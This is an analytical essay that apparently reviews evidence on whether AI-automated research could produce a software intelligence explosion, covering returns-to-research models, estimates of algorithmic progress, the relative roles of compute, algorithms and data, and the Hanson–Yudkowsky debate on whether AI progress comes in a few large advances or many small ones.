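A is the level of software, measured for example by its efficiency, and the left side is its growth rate. R is research effort and c is a constant. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, and the exponent λ accounts for this crowding. If λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52%. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same.

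When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency, A, doubles the number of systems the chips can run, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. With steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The table shows two cases, both with β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

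| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
| First ten doublings together | 45 months | 84 months |
| All later doublings together | 45 months | no limit |

With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, because 2^(−0.1) is 0.933. In the model, an unlimited number of doublings would therefore take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the total is seven and a half years. With λ = 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

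Software efficiency can't keep doubling forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation, and r has to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. The formula also leaves out the compute that experiments need and the difficulty of dividing research among millions of workers.

Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up slowly at first. After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times more efficient, but progress is only twice as fast as it was at the start. Such a gradual feedback loop doesn't easily explain the abrupt change in the slope of OpenAI's loss in February 2026. That would take a sudden change, such as a new system taking over a large share of the research within weeks.

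### How large the returns are

Researchers can estimate r from growth rates. If software and research effort both grow steadily, the left side of the formula is constant, so R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. It follows that

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an estimate of 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates and gives ranges as 90% or 95% intervals.

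| What improved | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of image-recognition models | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, as cited by Tadepalli |
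| Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The data are also poor. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of the methods, warns that such estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models by counting papers on language processing. This count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections. If effort in those fields grew more slowly than in language processing, the true r is higher.

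Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently models can be trained, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently models run. Tadepalli's main source does measure running efficiency, but it covers few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training.

Eth and Davidson adjust the measured values in both directions. They think post-training might raise r by as much as a factor of two, and new capabilities by another factor of two, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made all the past progress while their computing power was growing. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all AI research, but that nobody can be confident either way.

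These adjustments are educated guesses, and they matter as much as the data. Halving the values in the table, with no upward adjustment, would bring all but one below 1. A larger cut is also possible, because *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that an explosion is implausible if extra researchers are a poor substitute for extra compute.

Progress could still be fast for a while without an explosion. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

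If r is above 1, the speed of the acceleration also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, average Ho and Whitfill's results and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half.

I doubt that λ is that high. If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would raise the growth rate 2.6-fold, so researchers would have to help each other far more than they duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

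Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion. Besides becoming more efficient, AI systems have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will limit the speed of progress. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, since learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

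### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because the industry put far more money and people into research. Other fields show a similar pattern. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

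This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In the 43 years Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computer hardware overall and 5 for graphics chips. These figures count spending on equipment as well as people, so they aren't directly comparable with the estimates for software. Despite the high r, chip progress didn't explode, because better chips did little of the research on the next generation.

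### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep accelerating until it left people far behind. Thorstad gives five reasons:

- A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.
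- Good ideas become harder to find, and even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many cycles of self-improvement.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a job becomes instant, the job as a whole gets only ten times faster.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, for example.

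He also warns against extending a steep curve too far. A famous 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

The growth model only partly addresses his second reason. It already includes diminishing returns, through β, and progress accelerates in the model when the automated workforce grows fast enough to overcome them. The disagreement is therefore about the size of r, which the evidence is too weak to settle. Eth and Davidson agree that physical limits exist but see no reason why they should lie just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research.

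Thorstad's last reason depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and steady growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published the following year, is one. But neither chess odds nor task length measures how good a system is at improving AI, which the loop depends on.

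Thorstad's case is strongest against the most ambitious version of the idea. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad criticizes, imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe needs much less, about eight or nine more doublings of software efficiency. By an Epoch AI estimate that Eth and Davidson cite, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is roughly 16 doublings. Another eight or nine would therefore not be unusual in themselves, but researchers made the earlier ones with rapidly growing computing power, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

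## How the gains divide among compute, algorithms and data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language models became twice as efficient to train every eight months. Most later attempts to divide progress among compute, algorithms and data either extend or dispute its method.

### The estimate of 2024

Ho and colleagues gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, another standard text. They took the scaling law of 2022

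L = E + G/P^γ + B/D^β

and assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data. After t years of progress, a model with P parameters performs as if it had P·e^(pt), and D training tokens are worth D·e^(dt). Since training compute is proportional to P × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + d even if a developer never buys another chip.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3×. The revised conference paper gives a halving time of about 8 months, but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64× to 1.5× a year.

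The trend estimated by Ho and colleagues, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. (Later papers usually quote this figure for 2012 to 2023.) Training compute grew about a million-fold, so in log terms compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42%. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, though, and Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

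They also divided the credit using the Shapley value, a tool from game theory for inputs that work together. An input's Shapley value is the improvement it brings when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. In Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network, for example, data's share of the credit was 23% in one order and 34% in the other, so its Shapley share is about 29%. For language models, larger models and datasets received 60–95% of the credit and algorithms 5–40%. The share of algorithms shrank over time. In the conference version, it is 44% for the step from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 24% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3.

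Neither calculation can separate better algorithms from better data. If a model learns twice as much from each token, the formula gives the same result whether the developerchose a better algorithm or better text.

### Newer and faster estimates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't explain by more labour and capital and so attribute to technology. Software progress is likewise estimated as what is left after accounting for compute, so any mistake about the value of compute makes the estimate wrong too.

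The work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates the problem. To find the value of compute, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family on one recipe but at different sizes, so differences between them should reflect compute alone. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's capability by 0.168 units. The best models improved by 0.297 units a year more than their compute could explain, which gives a yearly software gain of

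e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the model family. The estimate is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone, because extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models much less than the Llama 2 models. Ho and colleagues found no explanation for this difference and give an overall range of 1× to 50×.

A simpler approach is to pick a capability level and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16× fall in compute per year, and an average weighted by his judgement of each level was 60×.

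Estimates of algorithmic progress extrapolated from a few data points can be absurd. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after the latter's release, with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 5^12-fold, or 244 million-fold, in a year. Estimates also depend on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for image recognition halves every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, a gain of about 3× a year, but every 0.67 months at 88%, a gain of about 250,000× a year.

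Distillation inflates these figures further. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and estimates usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but it couldn't have existed without BERT. Scher was measuring how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that others have already reached, and distillation helps far more with reaching that level than with exceeding it.

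| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, with post-training | 16× to 60× | |
| Scher's overall expectation | Catching up over the next year | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, with post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

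Anson Ho, the lead author of the papers in the first two rows, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes an older range for algorithmic efficiency gains, roughly 2× to 6× a year, and puts growth in training compute at about 5× a year. On those figures, algorithms supply 30% to 53% of the growth in effective compute.

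### Do differences between laboratories bias the estimates?

The 2024 formula measures the quality of algorithms only by date, so it assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly distort the result, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

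Estimates of algorithmic progress can be too low or too high when the quality of a laboratory's algorithms is related to how much data it uses. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but anyone who fits the formula will credit the whole advantage to data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If a laboratory with excellent algorithms is already ahead and sees no need for more data, while its weaker rivals use as much as they can to catch up, data will look less useful than it is and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high.

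Whitfill isn't sure which effect is stronger, but one comparison suggests the second. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, put the exponent on data (β in the formula) at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Correcting all of the estimated progress this way would reduce it from 3× a year to 1.13×. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data.

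He also ran simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The usual method gave estimates of 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he let laboratories differ.

Developers differ a lot in how efficiently they use training compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) predicted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from training compute, release period and developer. They found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's high figure is probably due in large part to its small Phi models, which learned from synthetic data from larger models. Even among models from the same developer, those at the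 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Once these differences are removed, the progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first and last thirds of a period from late 2022 to early 2025. That is about 3.5× a year, close to the 2024 estimate and far above Whitfill's pessimistic case. The method can't remove all of the bias he describes, because a developer may also give more compute to the individual models it expects to do best.

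Mertens and colleagues also explain how compute can be the main driver of progress for one purpose but not for another. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. They attribute 77% of the best early model's performance to its compute, and 88% for the best late model, GPT-4.5. But the compute that the major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, with about equal contributions from shared progress and individual developers' techniques. A company therefore mostly needs more chips to build the best model in the world, but mostly better methods and data to build a decent one cheaply.

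### Removing improvements one at a time

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which algorithm each model gets. They also test whether the large estimates are believable. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the later model's recipe nearly a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

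Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations on a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
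| Rescaling the numbers in each layer before the main calculation, not after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, in place of a simpler one | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the position of each token | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for reducing the step size | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains together overstates their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to build a Transformer in the style of 2017. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains gave 3.55. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9×, compared with 21.7× from multiplication. They compare an ablation to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The old engine would probably run worse there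 than it did in the Model T, because none of the other parts suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything this way, so they used gains reported in other papers of about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Even with these included, the total at small scale is about 76×, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

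### How a gain can grow with scale

The missing factor could come from improvements whose value increases with compute. Suppose an old and a new method have the same avoidable loss, ℓ, at compute C₀. The old method's avoidable loss falls with exponent α and the new one's with a larger exponent α′:

- old method: ℓ·(C/C₀)^(−α)
- new method: ℓ·(C′/C₀)^(−α′)

Here C is the compute of the old method and C′ is the compute with which the new one reaches the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

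C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^(α/α′)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so

gain = (C/C₀)^(1 − α/α′)

The earlier comparison of two designs used invented exponents, α = 0.04 and α′ = 0.05, which give a power of 0.2. The gain is then 1× at C₀, 4× at 1,000 times C₀ and 10× at 100,000 times C₀.

A researcher who tested the new method only at C₀ would see no benefit. If developers adopted it anyway and then raised their compute fivefold every year, the measured gain would grow by about 50% a year, reaching 56× after ten years. An observer who knew only the models' dates, compute and losses would see steady algorithmic progress, although nobody had invented anything since the first year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, makes the same argument about the 2024 estimate and calls the result "mostly a weird artifact" of the method.

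*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute, and capability equal to min(A, T)·T. While A is below T, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer buys more compute. Data from a period of rapidly growing compute would look the same as data from the ordinary model, in which capability is A·T.

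### The LSTM, the Transformer and the correction of 2022

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by training models of several sizes, and found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these exponents, the formula above gives a power of 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The measured advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later refinements seem to help about equally at every size.

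The 2022 correction of the scaling law also became more valuable with scale, though it doesn't involve a new exponent. Under the 2020 rule, a hundred times the compute should go into a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. Under the corrected rule, both should grow tenfold. Later researchers traced the mistake to Jared Kaplan and colleagues using small models, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and keeping the warm-up phase at the start of training the same length in every run.

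The mistake made little difference at first, because the two rules give similar models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the gain from the correction at about 1.2× for 10^20 FLOP and 3.7× for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the formula still holds at 10^24 FLOP, the gain there is about 18×. These figures assume that developers followed the 2020 rule, which outsiders can't confirm for many models.

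Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain over an LSTM in 2023 | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Correction of the scaling law | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows together make up 88% of the total. An earlier version of the paper put their share at 91% for 2025. The total grows by about 2.1× a year and falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

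The experiments were small, with models of at most 29 million parameters and final runs that took three days on eight chips. The largest run used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a further factor of about 100,000, and small errors in the exponents grow large over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in log terms.

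The comparison may also underrate the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has made a similar effort for LSTMs. But the training texts were only 128 tokens long, and the Transformer's advantage is probably larger on long texts. I trust the finding that this advantage grows with scale, because the gap widened within the measured range. The figure of 3,360× is much less certain, and its rough agreement with the 2024 estimate could be partly luck.

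Some improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted as fixed may also depend on scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a 2× gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers with higher estimates, one of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The two papers disagree on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

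### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

Loss is a poor measure of improvements in data, because it depends partly on how closely the test text resembles a model's training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP.

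The oldest recipe was from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens. Newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb started from far more of the web, and some were built with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and newer recipes gave 3.7×, so data accounted for 66% of the improvement in log terms. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding a fixed effect for each dataset to one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. This is much better evidence for Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really data progress than the examples he had in 2025, and it roughly matches Byrnes's guesses about nanochat.

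Together, the two gains come to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. That is well below most of the estimates from observed models, as one would expect from a small experiment if many improvements help only at scale. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest algorithmic change that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Patel and Han doubt that their numbers measure the full value of better recipes, because a test at a fixed small scale can't detect changes that let developers use more compute. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Bad text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites a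 paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

Synthetic data could change the result in the other direction, but Patel and Han didn't test it. A comparison that holds the dataset fixed can't settle the question either. In Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, for example, architecture appears to contribute the most in "speedruns", contests to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. Contestants must use the same data, so better data can't contribute.

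### What happens when pretraining loss stays fixed

Estimates based on pretraining loss also leave out post-training. Epoch AI lists gains of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques, and about 10× for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics exams. These gains can't be converted into a yearly rate because nobody has published enough figures on how much compute companies use for post-training.

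Ivanov's study of open-weight reasoning models measures capability directly. The models gained 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss, which was 52% (95% interval, 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and the result changed when he looked only at models from a single company.

If this is right, even a full explanation of changes in pretraining loss would miss about half of the recent progress in open models' capabilities. Post-training may not account for all of the missing half, since better pretraining data can also raise scores without lowering the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may spend much more on post-training.

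### Why the shares have no unique values

Better measurements would narrow these ranges but wouldn't produce a single correct division of the credit. If a developer adopts the method with the exponent of 0.05 while raising compute from C₀ to 10,000 times C₀, the result matches what the old method would achieve with 100,000 times C₀, so effective compute has grown 100,000-fold.

If we add the compute first, it multiplies effective compute by 10,000. The new method then multiplies it by another 10, which earns the method 20% of the credit in log terms. If we add the method first, it gains nothing because the two methods are equal at C₀, so compute gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the method 10%. That is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the developer's actual choices makes 10% more correct than 0% or 20%.

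The total gain also depends on which method we use as the baseline. In this example, effective compute grew 100,000-fold measured against the old method but only 10,000-fold measured against the new one, and by the second measure all of the growth came from compute. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their extrapolations. For a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, the algorithmic gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

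The gain from better algorithms has a definite size once both the compute and the old method are specified. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a developer in 2023 who had only LSTMs would have needed thousands of times more compute to match a rival with modern methods. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all the algorithmic progress since 2012, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law predicts for a single decade.

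## Whether progress is made of a few large advances or many small ones

Two changes, the Transformer and the corrected scaling law, account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023. If progress usually comes from a few large advances like these, it should be uneven and hard to forecast, and a team that finds the next one could leave its rivals far behind. If most of the gain comes from hundreds of small improvements, progress should be steadier, and it should be harder to monopolise because no team is likely to find more than a fraction of them.

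In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies the future of AI, the economist Robin Hanson explained how the size of advances affects forecasts. Suppose a goal is 200 years away on average. If reaching it takes one discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it comes next year. If it takes many small steps, it will probably take within about 10% of 200 years, and there is virtually no chance of reaching it next year. If the goal takes N independent discoveries, one after another, each equally likely to come at any time, the standard deviation of the total time is the average divided by √N. That is 200 years for one discovery and 20 years for a hundred.

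### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and insight

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this since at least 1998. In a mailing-list exchange that year, Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights made up most of AI progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so lots of little insights must matter. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* by citing new research that challenged the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

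Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. He imagined creatures that evolve an ability to add 5 to things, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Someone who understands addition can handle all these cases. He thought programmers with such insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without them.

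After a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the "architecture" of thinking were. He used "architecture" to mean the general design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows. Yudkowsky had argued that humans dominate chimpanzees so completely that a better brain design must have played a large part. Hanson replied that language had let humans accumulate culture, which didn't require a big change in architecture. He also cited research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and the experience of older AI researchers, who saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. In his view, most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

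Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted DeepMind's Go program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessor, and was better than any human after three days of playing itself. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, and that two big research gains in a row would have impressed him more.

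Language models have since given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. One fairly simple design now handles translation, programming and legal questions, which Yudkowsky's view explains better than Hanson's expectation that intelligence would need many specialised tools. But the models learned most of what they know from human writing, using enormous amounts of computing power, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content and hardware. Content also doesn't have to accumulate in small steps, because once developers had a method that could learn from the web, they could add a vast amount in a single training run.

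### What citations can show

In 2018 Hanson proposed a test that wouldn't depend on one famous program. He pointed to a study of how often researchers cite each paper in a given field and year. If you divide each paper's citations by the field's average, most fields have nearly the same roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. Hanson argued that if advances in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated too, and he expected that they weren't.

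A lognormal distribution of citations lies between the extremes of a few large advances and many small ones. If the natural logarithm of citation counts has a standard deviation of 1, for example, the top 1% of papers get 9% of all citations and the top 10% get 39%. Papers outside the top 10% then get most of the citations, though a typical paper gets far fewer than a leading one.

Hanson later noted that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field, not its size. The most important paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better, and every field would look equally lumpy. He thought this unlikely and suggested data on the value of patents as a more direct measure. But very different fields do have nearly identical curves, as they would if citations depended on rank, so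 the test is weak without another measure of the size of advances. It also can't cover work that AI companies keep secret.

### How algorithms have improved since the 1940s

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) measured the size of advances directly for a different kind of program. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem exactly, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, replacing an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes n·log₂(n) makes sorting a million items about 50,000 times faster.

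Nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These large gains usually came when the number of steps had grown exponentially with the size of the problem and a new algorithm made it grow much more slowly. One such problem is arranging n items in a search tree to make lookups as quick as possible. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut the number of steps from exponential to n³, and the same year two other researchers cut it to n·log(n). No exact algorithm has beaten that growth rate since. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress came in rare, large steps, while hardware improved smoothly.

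The value of an improvement also depended on the size of the problem:

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The study can't show that small improvements are unimportant, because its definition excludes them. A hundred changes that each made a program 5% faster would together make it about 130 times faster, but none of them would count. Training a neural network is also a poor match for the problems in the study, because it has no exact answer and nobody knows the best possible method.

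### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, or a 95-year jump.

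The group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, caused by 63 events. Many were in sparse or noisy data, where a departure from the trend means little. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that put a technology more than a century ahead of a clear trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
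- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. Some jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. This happened at least once in fourteen of the fifteen trends that had such changes, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

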